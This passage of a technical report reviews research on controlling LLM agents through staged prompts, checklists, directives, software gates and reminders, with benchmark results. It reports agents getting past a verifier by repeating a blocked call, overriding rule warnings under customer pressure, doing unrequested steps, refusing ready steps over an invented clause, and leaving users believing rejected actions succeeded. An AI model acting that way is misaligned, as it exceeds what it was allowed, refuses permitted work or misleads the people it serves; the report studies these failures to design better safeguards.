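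The system blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call succeeds. A stronger agent may have less to gain from the system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result on the airline tasks rose from 72 to 78 percent, and a simpler safeguard that only checked proposed changes did just as well. The verifier adds about $0.40 to each conversation.

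### When a stage is really finished

All these designs need a way to decide that a stage is complete. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, argue that a permitted move through a graph doesn't show that the agent did the work. Their system also gives the model one stage's prompt and tools at a time, but a separate program checks the files the agent has produced before the next stage can begin. If anything is missing, the program lists it in the prompt and runs the stage again.

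The StateGate paper reports one test, a security audit with a hidden flaw. An agent in an ordinary staged workflow produced thousands of readable source files, as its stage required, but examined almost none of them and missed the flaw. The agent in StateGate found it. The paper doesn't name the model or report repeated runs, so the test illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how well StateGate solves it.

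Their theoretical argument also needs care. Suppose a workflow has m required transitions and the checking program misjudges each with probability δ. If the errors are independent, the program judges all of them correctly with probability

(1 − δ)^m

which doesn't depend on the length of the context. With 20 transitions and an error rate of 1 percent, that comes to about 82 percent. It reaches 100 percent only if the program never errs. Even then, the program can only stop an agent from moving on without the right files. It can't make the agent produce them or tell whether the analysis inside them is any good.

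The objection matters most when the agent itself reports that a stage is done. It matters less for JourneyBench's loan procedure, which leaves a stage based on a value returned by a tool.

### Skills that the model loads itself

In a staged workflow, code decides which instructions the model sees, whereas skills leave much of that decision to the model. As *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes, the harness first shows the model only each skill's name and a short description. The model loads the full instructions when it judges a skill relevant, and opens any extra files only if those instructions refer to them.

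The obvious risk is that the model never loads the skill. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports tests of an agent on recent features of Next.js, the company's web framework. The agent did not load the relevant skill in 56 percent of cases, and its pass rate was 53 percent whether or not the skill was available. An explicit instruction to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79 percent. Putting an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, where the agent always saw it, raised the pass rate to 100 percent.

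The test was probably small, since every pass rate matches a fraction with a denominator of 19. The index listed only where to find the documentation, so the agent still had to open the files as it needed them. The result supports always showing the model a good list of what is available, but it doesn't support loading every instruction in advance.

In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared loading skills on demand with loading all of them. They put a random code inside each skill and asked three small models for the code from the skill that fitted a request. The table gives the share of correct answers, first for loading every skill and then for loading on demand.

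| Model | 5 skills | 20 skills | 50 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.17 → 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.68 → 0.38 | 0.29 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.42 → 0.96 | 0.13 → 0.72 |

With 20 or more skills, loading them on demand usually worked better than loading them all at once, although Qwen3-8B did worse with on-demand loading at 20. With 100 skills, loading everything always failed because the text no longer fitted in the 32,000-token window, so this result is weak evidence about models with much larger windows. The study measured whether a model could find the right skill, not whether it then followed the instructions.

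Results with a stronger model are less dramatic. *Skill Blocks* (Nakasuji, 2026) compared an always-loaded skill with three ways of loading parts of it on demand, using a service that reported its model as GPT-5.5. None of the five benchmarks showed a statistically significant difference in quality. On ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where a task usually needs only one of 16 procedures, the agent completed 57 of 84 tasks with the whole skill loaded and 50 to 62 with the other methods. Every version completed every task on two of the other benchmarks, so these were too easy to reveal a difference.

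The skills were also fairly short, roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. For a capable model and a skill of that size, the main reason to load the skill on demand is to reduce input tokens. On-demand loading did so when most of the skill was irrelevant to the task.

### What the model can no longer see

Replacing the prompt at each stage hides the rest of the procedure. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *FlowAgent*, describe the difference formally. If H is the history and G the whole procedure, an agent with a static prompt chooses its next action from (H, G). An agent at node v of a staged workflow chooses from

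(φ_v(H), ψ_v(G))

where φ_v selects the history that node v can use and ψ_v selects the part of the procedure that it can see. A developer may leave the history complete, as StateFlow does, but the model still can't plan for a stage that is missing from ψ_v(G).

This becomes a problem when people don't follow the expected order. Shi and colleagues list three common ways this happens: a user changes or cancels the request, skips ahead or goes back, or doesn't answer the question. Someone booking a hospital appointment might stop to ask about a medical condition and then want to resume the booking. A graph with 10 stages would need 90 edges, each with its own condition, to let users jump from any stage to any other.

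FlowAgent keeps the whole procedure in the prompt and attaches prerequisites to individual actions. The agent can discuss anything, but code prevents it from announcing the result of a booking that it hasn't made. In the telecommunications test by Kang and colleagues, an agent using FlowAgent succeeded in all four attempts on 35 percent of tasks, compared with 25 percent for an agent alone and 67.5 percent for one using PolicyGuide. But Kang and colleagues automatically converted their own graph into FlowAgent's format, and a workflow written specifically for FlowAgent might have done better.

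JourneyBench's dynamic agent can handle a correction within a stage. In one transcript, a loan applicant says he is salaried, then says he is self-employed, and the agent collects his income details again. If he had noticed the mistake a stage later, the graph would have had no route back, because the benchmark's graphs don't allow loops. The simulated customers follow paths that the graph already contains, so the scores don't reflect how often real customers would need to return to an earlier stage.

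## Showing, directing and enforcing the state of a task

JourneyBench changed several things at once. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) kept the model, the rules and the requests the same and varied only how the task state reached the agent. It is the closest so far to a controlled test of assembled prompts, though most of it uses artificial tasks and two Qwen models.

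### The state machine and the four conditions

The agent works on a procurement project of 5 to 18 steps, such as choosing a vendor or placing an order. A brief in the system prompt lists the steps and their prerequisites, so every condition includes a static prompt. Outside the prompt, a state machine stores the steps, the prerequisites of each one, and any finished step that the user has ordered the agent to redo. It gives each step one of four statuses:

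- cancelled, if the user has cancelled it
- done, if a receipt shows that the agent carried it out
- blocked, if a prerequisite isn't done yet
- to do, in all other cases

Each step has a completion code, and each request has a new work-order number. The agent carries out a step by writing a receipt, which is a line that contains both. If the agent claims to have finished something without writing a receipt, the status doesn't change.

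The four conditions are:

1. **Transcript alone.** The model gets the brief and the conversation so far, and has to work out the state for itself.
2. **Checklist.** The harness adds a list of all the steps and their current statuses to every user message.
3. **Directive.** The harness adds one line, called a directive, that tells the agent what the state implies for the present request. For example, it might say that the step is blocked and the agent should not perform it. To choose the line, the harness first makes a separate call to the same model, the matcher, to find out which step the user means.
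4. **Gate.** The agent gets the same directive, and software also rejects any attempt to carry out a blocked or cancelled step, or to repeat a finished one without an order to redo it.

The checklist has a slight advantage because it always shows the correct state, while the directives and the gate rely on a state machine that the model built from the brief and might have got wrong. In the two settings where the researchers gave the gate the correct state machine, its score changed by at most 2 episodes in 128.

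### Forty-four turns with traps

Every episode has 44 turns, however many steps the project has. The user asks for steps out of order and, midway through, cancels one and changes some prerequisites. Each episode also includes two requests for blocked steps, two new requests for finished steps, one question about the cancelled step, and one genuine order to redo something.

An episode counts as a strict success only if the agent performs each ready, requested step exactly once, does nothing else, and obeys the order to redo. A program checks this by matching text, without a model as judge. The measure is harsh because one mistake fails the whole episode. With the transcript alone, Qwen3-235B handled 91 percent of the scored turns correctly on ten-step projects but completed only 38 percent of episodes without a mistake.

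### How much each condition helped

The table gives the share of episodes that were strict successes, with 128 episodes behind each figure.

| Model | Steps | Transcript alone | Checklist | Directive | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 15 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
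| Qwen3.6-35B | 10 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Without reasoning, the directive was significantly better than the checklist, and the gate significantly better than the directive, for both models and both project sizes. The checklist was significantly better than the transcript only for Qwen3-235B at ten steps. With reasoning, no neighbouring conditions differed significantly at ten steps, and at 15 steps only the checklist's lead over the transcript was significant. The researchers compared only neighbouring conditions, so we can't tell from these tests whether the larger gap between 0.80 and 0.95 is real.

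The gate's high scores are almost no evidence about the model's adherence, because a simple program that tried to carry out every request, without tracking anything, would score 0.99 behind the same gate. The gate also can't make an agent act. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-235B sometimes declined steps that were ready, and in nine cases it cited a made-up clause about the project being terminated.

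The checklist's scores are low partly because the main scoring counts some correct refusals as carrying out the step. This happens when an agent quotes the completion code and the new order number in its refusal. Zhang and colleagues also report a more lenient scoring that ignores such quotations. On ten-step projects without reasoning, Qwen3-235B's four scores then become 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98, and only the checklist's gain over the transcript remains significant. Under this scoring, most of the improvement comes from showing the state.

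A second version of the test helps to settle this. In it, the agent must call a real tool to carry out a step, so quoting a number in a refusal has no effect. Over 50 ten-step episodes, Qwen3-235B scored 0.34 with the transcript, 0.62 with the checklist, 0.96 with directives and 0.98 with the gate. The checklist cut repeated steps from 39 to 2, but the agent still carried out 20 steps too early, compared with 2 with directives. Directives therefore seem to add a lot for this model, while the gate adds little more.

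Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.52, 0.58, 0.88 and 0.88 with tools. When the user asked for a blocked step, it often completed the missing prerequisites itself and then carried out the step. The gate allowed every call because each step was ready by the time the agent reached it. A stricter gate that also rejected anything the user hadn't asked for raised the score to 0.96, but the gain wasn't statistically significant with 50 episodes.

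### One sentence in the brief

All the scores so far come from tests with a brief that says each step is performed once and a new mention of a finished step is not an order to redo it. Without that rule in the brief, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 29 percent of ten-step episodes with reasoning and the transcript alone, compared with 80 percent when the rule was included. Part of that gap may come from the order of the requests, which also changed between the two tests.

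DeepSeek V4 Pro is the strongest model in the study, but the researchers compared all four conditions on it only with the brief that lacks the sentence, in 32 episodes of 15 steps each. Without reasoning, it scored 0.69, 0.84, 0.94 and 0.97, and no score differed significantly from the next. With reasoning, it scored 0.38, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.97, and only the rise from 0.38 to 0.94 was significant.

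They then added the missing sentence to DeepSeek V4 Pro's prompt and repeated the same requests with the transcript alone. With reasoning, its successes rose from 16 to 32 out of 32, so a static prompt that stated the rule clearly was enough for a perfect score without a checklist, directive or gate. Without reasoning, successes rose only from 4 to 11.

The result of 4 shows how fragile findings from these small samples are. The same model with the same brief had succeeded 22 times out of 32 on the earlier schedule of requests.

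### A finished step mentioned again

The most common mistake with the transcript alone was repeating a finished step. In one episode, the agent obtains an insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user asks it to sort out the delivery insurance and gives a new order number. The agent should reply that this is already done. With the transcript alone, Qwen3-235B obtained the certificate again. With the checklist, it noted that the step was marked as done but still repeated it. With the directive, it confirmed the earlier work and stopped.

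To find the cause of this mistake, Zhang and colleagues took about 250 such turns from episodes where the agent had only the transcript. They kept the conversation before each turn fixed, changed one thing, and sampled eight replies. The table shows the share of replies that repeated the finished step. The agent acts by writing a line in the "text" columns and by calling a tool in the "tools" column, whose figures come from 100 turns.

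| What changed | Qwen3-235B, text | Qwen3-235B, tools | Qwen3.6-35B, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Checklist in the user turn | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Checklist in the system prompt | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Only this step's "done" line, in the user turn | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Directive in the user turn | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Directive in the system prompt | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
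| Agent's own receipt rewritten as prose | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Agent's own receipt deleted | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.91 |

Qwen3-235B mostly failed because it did not check whether the step was already done. When given each unchanged request once more, it repeated the step 52 times. In 42 of those replies, it confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without mentioning that the step was done.

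Showing the model only the relevant line of the checklist worked no better than showing it the whole list, so the checklist's length doesn't seem to have been the problem. Telling the model what to do about that line helped most.

Qwen3.6-35B failed differently. In 58 of its 103 repeats, it wrote that the step was already done, then wrote the line that carried it out again. When it had to call a tool instead, it repeated finished steps in only 2 percent of replies, so its figures in the table greatly overstate how often it would repeat real work.

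### The same words in the system prompt

Where the harness put the directive mattered as much as whether there was one. Over whole episodes without reasoning, moving it from the user's message to the system prompt had these effects:

| Model | Steps | Directive, user message | Directive, system prompt | Gate, user message | Gate, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
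| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Putting the directive in the system prompt worked no better than having no directive, and for the smaller model it worked worse. The gate also became less effective because, although it could still block wrong actions, the agent left more of the right ones undone.

In the migration example at the start of this report, software rewrites the system prompt at every step, which is the arrangement that failed here. These results suggest that the line about the current step should go next to the current request. They can't show whether the message role or the distance from the request is responsible, because moving the line changes both. Models from other companies may give system prompts more weight than these two do.

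The researchers tested two other explanations for the checklist's weakness. The harness normally leaves old checklists in the history, where they might confuse the model, but deleting them didn't help. The model might also have misidentified the step the user meant, but naming the step without adding an instruction lowered Qwen3-235B's score on ten-step projects from 0.52 to 0.34.

### Records that the agent writes or retrieves

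In another condition, the agent kept its own ledger. The brief required it to write a status line whenever a step changed, and the harness showed it the resulting list, unchecked, every turn. Even so, Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 0.70 with ten steps and 0.79 with 15, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 with the checklist that was always right.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model commits more to a status it writes down than to one it reads. The experiment with finished steps offers some support for this. Qwen3-235B repeated the step more often when the researchers rewrote the agent's own receipt as ordinary prose, and the repeat rate rose to 79 percent when they deleted the receipt.

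But the ledger didn't reduce repeats. The agent repeated finished steps 27 and 21 times in 128 episodes with its own ledger, and 25 and 19 times with the checklist. When it repeated the step that the user had just mentioned, that step was nearly always already marked as done in its ledger.

The ledger's lead almost disappears under the lenient scoring, where it scores 0.81 and 0.80 and the checklist scores 0.79 and 0.77. Much of the lead may therefore come from the agent with the checklist more often quoting an order number while correctly refusing. This evidence doesn't justify replacing an accurate record with the model's own notes.

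Retrieved memories were a far worse record. In this condition, the agent saw the brief, the last two exchanges and memories that software selected for the current request, instead of the full transcript. One version retrieved the five most similar past exchanges and succeeded in 0 and 2 of 128 episodes. The other used Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from a conversation, and never succeeded.

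Most errors were steps the agent should have carried out but didn't. To act on a request, the agent needs to know whether each prerequisite is done, whether the user has cancelled anything, and whether the step itself is finished. A search for text that resembles the request won't necessarily find all of that. The strict scoring makes the results look worse, since one missing fact in 44 turns is enough to fail, but the transcript scored 0.38 and 0.50 under the same rule.

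Adding the five similar exchanges to the full transcript raised the scores to 0.67 and 0.71. Adding Mem0's memories made no significant difference. The similar exchanges contained the agent's receipts word for word, while Mem0 restated them in prose. When the agent repeated a step despite having the similar exchanges, they never included the receipt for that step. When it repeated a step with Mem0, the memories often recorded that the step was complete.

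### When the harness is wrong

Directives depend on the matcher, and matching is easy when every request closely follows the wording of the brief. To make it harder, the researchers had another model reword the requests, then ran 64 episodes of 15 steps with Qwen3-235B. The directive condition fell from 0.92 to 0.58 and the gate from 1.00 to 0.78. The transcript and checklist conditions didn't change significantly.

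The matcher still identified the right step 97.7 percent of the time. But an episode has 19 such requests, so if errors were independent, only about 64 percent of episodes (0.977¹⁹) would be error-free.

Nearly all the errors came from one phrase. When the user asked for "the major equipment acquisition", the matcher often chose a different step that also involved equipment. If that step was finished, the harness sent the agent a message that the work was already done, and the agent never sent the main equipment order. With the transcript alone, the same model interpreted the phrase correctly, so the extra machinery caused the mistake.

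Missed steps explain only part of the fall, since 15 of the 27 episodes that failed with directives had no missed step. The gate probably did better because it could still stop the agent from following a wrong directive to carry out something finished or blocked, although the researchers don't break down those failures.

Neither design handled ambiguous requests well. When a request could have meant either of two ready steps, the agent should have asked which one. The matcher correctly selected neither step, so the harness issued no directive. The agent picked a step anyway in 23 of 111 cases under the directive design and 32 under the gate design.

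The record itself can also be wrong. In another test, the researchers introduced random errors into the gate's state machine. Success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with an average of 0.8 errors per episode, to 0.41 with about 2, and to 0.06 with 6.5. In episodes with exactly one error, wrongly marking a step as done caused failure in all 12 cases, while losing a prerequisite caused no failures in 16 cases.

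Most of this damage came from the agent obeying a false directive, and the gate rarely rejected anything. Such errors are hard to notice because the log contains no refused action. A separate log of receipts would be a good safeguard. The researchers calculated that rebuilding the list of finished steps from the receipts would have corrected at least 97 percent of the decisions that the errors changed.

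A gate can also leave the user believing that a rejected action was completed. The agent normally learned of a rejection at the next turn, after the user had read its reply. In one set of episodes with Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 rejected actions looked completed in the conversation. When the agent learned of the rejection immediately and could rewrite its reply, this fell to 0 of 89, and the success rate did not drop.

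### Airline rules

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, which they hadn't designed. A model converted the airline's policy into 16 rules that software could check against the database. They compared four agents, all with the full policy in their system prompts. The first had no further help. The second received the relevant facts and rules whenever it looked up or changed a record. The third got a warning before making a call that would break a rule, but could repeat the call to override the warning. The fourth had a gate that refused such calls outright.

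These are the results for Qwen3-235B without reasoning, over 100 runs per version:

| Version | Tasks passed | Runs with a wrong change to a record | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the system prompt only | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Facts and rules shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The gate's 15-point gain in tasks passed is significant, but so are the gains from the other two methods, and the three don't clearly differ. Showing the state did almost as well as the gate at getting more tasks completed, but only the gate prevented every forbidden change. Eight times, the agent broke the rule despite a warning, usually under pressure from the customer. In one case, it cancelled an ineligible booking "as a goodwill gesture".

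The gate made no significant difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73 percent of tasks without it and 75.5 percent with it. The rules could have caught a violation in only 3.5 percent of this model's runs, compared with 24 percent for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3.6-35B made many other mistakes that eligibility rules cannot catch, such as booking the wrong flight for a customer who was allowed to change flights.

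The researchers had corrected two of the rules by checking them against the benchmark's own solutions. When they had the model convert the same policy again, without those corrections, the new rules would have blocked 10 of the 49 changes in the correct solutions. A company without a set of correct solutions might not discover such errors until customers complained.

### Where enforcement hurt

PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to do things at the right moment. It simulates a week in 80 short scenes, and the agent must carry out each of 81 intentions when its cue arrives. The cue may be an event in the scene, a time of day, or a change the agent sees only if it looks. The score, from 0 to 1, falls when the agent misses an intention or acts at the wrong time.

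The harness kept a record of each intention, its cue and its status. For directives, a matcher checked the scene and reported which intentions were due. The researchers also tested two gates, one that rejected any action the matcher hadn't identified as due and one that rejected only actions the record marked as done or cancelled. The scores are averages of four runs.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
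|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ledger written by the agent | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate based on recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Here the plain checklist was best or tied for best, and it beat the agent's own ledger. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate based on judgement did worse than the transcript alone, rejecting about 22 actions per run, of which about 17 were due. Directives had a milder version of the same problem. Only 72 percent of the announcements that Qwen3-235B received were correct, and the model generally acted on the wrong ones too.

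The two benchmarks differ in how the software decides that an action is wrong. In the airline tasks, whether a customer may cancel a flight depends on the fare, booking date and insurance, which are all in the database. In PM-Bench, the software has to interpret whether a scene contains the cue for an intention, and the matcher was no better at this than the agent. Enforcement helps when the software can determine the right answer from the record and the agent often gets it wrong. The record was not enough to determine the answer on PM-Bench, and Qwen3.6-35B did not often get it wrong on the airline tasks.

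All the PM-Bench runs used the same simulated week, so the ranking could change with another one.

### A ledger and a gate together

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models with a design that both displays the task state and enforces it. Whenever the agent successfully looks up a record, software copies the result into a ledger under a fixed heading, such as the order number. The harness shows the model the whole ledger on every call, along with the usual policy and history. Before the agent changes anything, a gate checks the proposed call against the ledger, using 28 rules that the developers wrote by hand.

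In one retail conversation, a customer wants to return a tablet and have the money refunded to his Mastercard. The agent agrees and asks him to confirm. When it tries to issue the refund, the gate checks the ledger, which shows that he paid with a gift card, and rejects the call with the reason. The agent explains this, the customer reluctantly accepts a refund to the gift card, and the second attempt goes through. The gate checks the agent's actions but not its messages to the customer, so it blocked the wrong refund only after the agent had promised it.

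The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent passed in a single attempt, without and with LedgerAgent.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.0 → 74.0 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 90.8 → 76.5 | 15.0 → 25.0 |
| GLM-5 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 80.3 → 75.9 | 20.0 → 27.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 33.6 → 58.1 | 81.8 → 74.8 | 18.8 → 28.8 |

Every model tested in all four domains improved, by 3 to 7 points on average. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which were tested only in retail and airline, improved by an average of 12 and 16 points.

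The gate had no rules for telehealth, so the gains there must come from showing the ledger. These gains are rough estimates, though, because they are based on only 20 tasks.

In telecom, all three models did worse. The paper reports better telecom results on tasks that require a change to a record, but such tasks make up 94 of the 114, so this is hard to reconcile with these figures. The fall is possibly because telecom customers can change settings themselves. The ledger contains only what the agent last looked up, so it can show an old setting as the current one, which may again be worse than showing nothing.

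The ledger has a similar gap after the agent changes a record, because it doesn't update until the agent looks the record up again. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes a later design in which a separate agent updates the ledger from each tool's response. The design also stores known side effects, such as a change to an asset that also alters its priority.

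In 70 percent of the failures that remained with LedgerAgent across Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, the agent never took a required action. It often looked up the right records, ran into a complication such as a payment limit, and handed the customer to a human even though the policy offered a way to continue.

### A renewed list of constraints

The records described so far mainly track facts and progress. A harness can also list constraints that come up during the session, as Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) did in *AdaPlanBench*. Their benchmark has 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. The agent proposes a plan, and if the plan breaks a hidden constraint, the simulated user reveals it. For example, there may be no iron in the house, or the user may be uneasy about very hot tools. The agent then revises its plan, and the process repeats until a plan satisfies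 every constraint or the agent stops making progress.

Agents often broke constraints that the user had already revealed, about 0.8 times per task on average across ten models. The researchers therefore gave four models a list of all the constraints revealed so far at every turn, replacing the previous list each time. The list added no new information, because the constraints were still in the conversation.

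The list typically raised the share of tasks that ended with a plan satisfying every constraint by 5 to 15 percent. Accuracy, which also requires the plan to be safe, practical and likely to work, rose by less than 3 percent for three of the four models.

This fits the main results, from runs without the list. Gemini-3.1-Pro satisfied every constraint on 91 percent of tasks and GPT-5 on 90 percent, but Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy was 35 percent and GPT-5's was 68 percent. When the obvious tools are unavailable, the agent has to think of another method, and reminding it that there is no iron doesn't tell it what that method is.

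Liu and colleagues also tried telling the agent what was wrong with a plan that satisfied the constraints but wasn't good enough. Accuracy rose by around 10 percent, but the share of plans that satisfied every constraint fell by roughly 40 percent for two open models and 20 percent for two proprietary ones. The agents broke constraints they had been following when they tried to fix the newest complaint.

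## Repeating instructions during a session, and where to put them

A harness can keep a static prompt and still repeat a rule when the agent needs it, by adding a short reminder just before the model's next call. If the harness never adds the reminder, the original rule is still in the prompt.

### Reminders that respond to events

Bui gives the example of a coding agent whose system prompt tells it to run the tests after every edit. The agent does this for the first few turns, but after 20 tool calls it stops without notice. Bui reports consistently seeing failures like this in sessions with more than 15 tool calls.

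OpenDev's answer is a set of eight detectors, pieces of code that look for a known problem after each step. They fire when the agent:

- doesn't retry after a tool call fails
- reads files or searches five or more times in a row
- repeats a tool call after a refusal
- declares the job finished with items left on its to-do list
- keeps working after it has finished the list
- doesn't act on a plan that the user has approved
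- ignores the results from a subagent, a second agent that did part of the job
- ends with an empty message

When a detector fires, the harness looks up a template in a text file and fills in details such as the unfinished items. Failed tool calls have six templates, one for each kind of error. For example, if an edit fails because the file has changed, the agent gets a reminder to read the file again and retry. In an earlier version, the reminder was just to try again, and Bui reports that the specific messages worked much better.

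The harness also limits how often it repeats reminders. It sends at most two about unfinished items, three about a failed call, and one about an approved plan. If the agent still doesn't respond, the harness lets it continue. Without these limits, some reminders appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them.

In the example about running tests, the eight detectors would catch an agent that stops early, but not one that skips the tests and finishes its list. A developer who relies on this method has to anticipate each kind of failure and write code that recognises it early enough for a reminder to help. In the migration example, a reminder to ask before deleting is useless once the rows are gone, so an earlier event, such as the agent's search for duplicates, would have to trigger it.

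OpenDev sends reminders in the user role. Bui argues that after 40 turns another system message no longer stands out, while a user message looks like a new event that needs a response. As evidence, Bui reports that user-role reminders produced "noticeably higher compliance rates" in early experiments, but gives no figures, models or number of runs. The paper also describes error-recovery text as a user message in one section and a system message in the next.

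### Formatting rules under extra work

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) gives figures, but for single prompts rather than long sessions. Each of 90 prompts combined a writing task with a formatting rule that a program could check, such as using only capital letters. Mittal then added a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the formatting rule, with ranges across the kinds of added task.

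| Model | Original prompt | Extra work added | Extra work, prominent rule and closing reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 66.7–83.6 | 92.6–98.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.3 | 72.2–84.4 | 91.5–100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.9 | 70.4–87.8 | 90.0–100 |

The extra work lowered adherence by between 1 and 20 percentage points (the abstract gives 2 to 21). Adherence more than recovered in the last column, but the reminder may not be the only reason, because those prompts also differed in other ways. Mittal put the rule first, under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", added a closing sentence about following it, and removed the original writing task. The model therefore had less to do, and with one arithmetic problem its replies were about half as long.

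Removing the writing task also removed an ambiguity about whether a rule applied to the written piece or to the whole reply. One prompt asked for a rap song that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, then asked for a news summary. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath, as many people would have, but Mittal counts this as forgetting the rule. The ambiguity matters because rules about how to end a reply had some of the largest losses, up to 50 points, while bans on commas or particular words mostly held. That pattern is roughly the reverse of Gamage's finding that prohibitions fade, but it rests on six prompts for each type of rule.

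A second experiment is a fairer test of the reminder, because only the closing sentence changed. The prompts had one to five formatting rules and up to three arithmetic problems. The reminder raised the share of replies that satisfied every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Across combinations of rules and problems, the effect ranged from a gain of about 25 points to a loss of 30, but with ten prompts per combination, these extremes could easily be due to chance. With only one rule, the models followed it 80 to 100 percent of the time without a reminder. Stating the rule clearly and separately from other work probably helped more than repeating it.

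### User message or system prompt

*SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict OpenDev's choice of the user role. Its software monitors an agent's work and writes short guidelines, such as defining all variables before running code, based on what goes wrong or could go faster. The researchers tried putting these guidelines in different places for a team of agents built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research with several tools.

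| Where the guidelines went | Tasks solved | Errors | Times an agent hit the step limit | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 32.7% | 1,714 | 255 | 9,824 |
| System prompt | 46.1% | 1,461 | 227 | 7,430 |
| User prompt | 41.2% | 1,000 | 130 | 7,408 |
| Lasting ones in the system prompt, task-specific ones in the user prompt | 35.8% | 1,204 | 141 | 7,319 |
| Saved ones in the system prompt, new ones in the user prompt | 43.6% | 1,109 | 139 | 6,620 |

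Pei and colleagues think that guidelines in the user prompt cause over-compliance, where the agent follows them too literally and stops before it has explored enough. They suggest that the same advice works as background when it is in the system prompt, which leaves the agent freer to experiment.

That hypothesis is reasonable, but the data only partly support it. Agents with guidelines in the user prompt made fewer errors and hit the step limit less often, but they took almost as many steps in total as agents with guidelines in the system prompt, so they can't have stopped much earlier on average. The difference in tasks solved is 8 out of 165, which could be due to chance. The two groups also received different text, because the software writes guidelines as the agents work. It made 1,648 updates with the user prompt and 1,379 with the system prompt.

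The two results don't directly conflict, because Bui looked at whether agents obeyed a reminder, while Pei and colleagues counted solved tasks. An agent can obey more often and still solve fewer tasks. Bui also compared user messages with new system messages late in the conversation, whereas Pei and colleagues put guidelines in the system prompt itself, and neither tested the other's arrangement.

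Even so, different outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because the better role can change when the outcome stays the same. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to check their work, either at the start or in reminders along the way. They tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), with three attempts per task. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

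| Instruction to check the work | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| At the start, in the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| After each edit, system role | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| After each edit, user role | +5.4 | −0.3 |
| A few turns after an edit, system role | +3.8 | +3.1 |

Reminders after edits worked better in the user role on one benchmark and worse on the other. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. Qwen3.7-Max gained 14.3 points on Terminal-Bench with user-role reminders but lost 4.6 on SWE-bench. Only the system-role reminders were labelled as automated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of role. A model might mistake an unlabelled reminder for a real person intervening.

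The same study shows that agents can obey a reminder and still fail the task. On Terminal-Bench, agents ran a command within two turns of 90 to 97 percent of the user-role reminders, but success rose by only 5.4 points. In one case, Kimi-K2.7-Code checked that a document compiled but didn't notice that it had made word substitutions the task didn't allow.

Other evidence on placement depends just as much on the setting. In the procurement tests, two Qwen models followed directives far better when they were in the user's message than in the system prompt, while in the Harness-IF pilot the two places had equal precedence. A sensible default is to keep general guidance in the system prompt and to test which message role works best for later additions on the model being used.

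### When to remind, and how much to say

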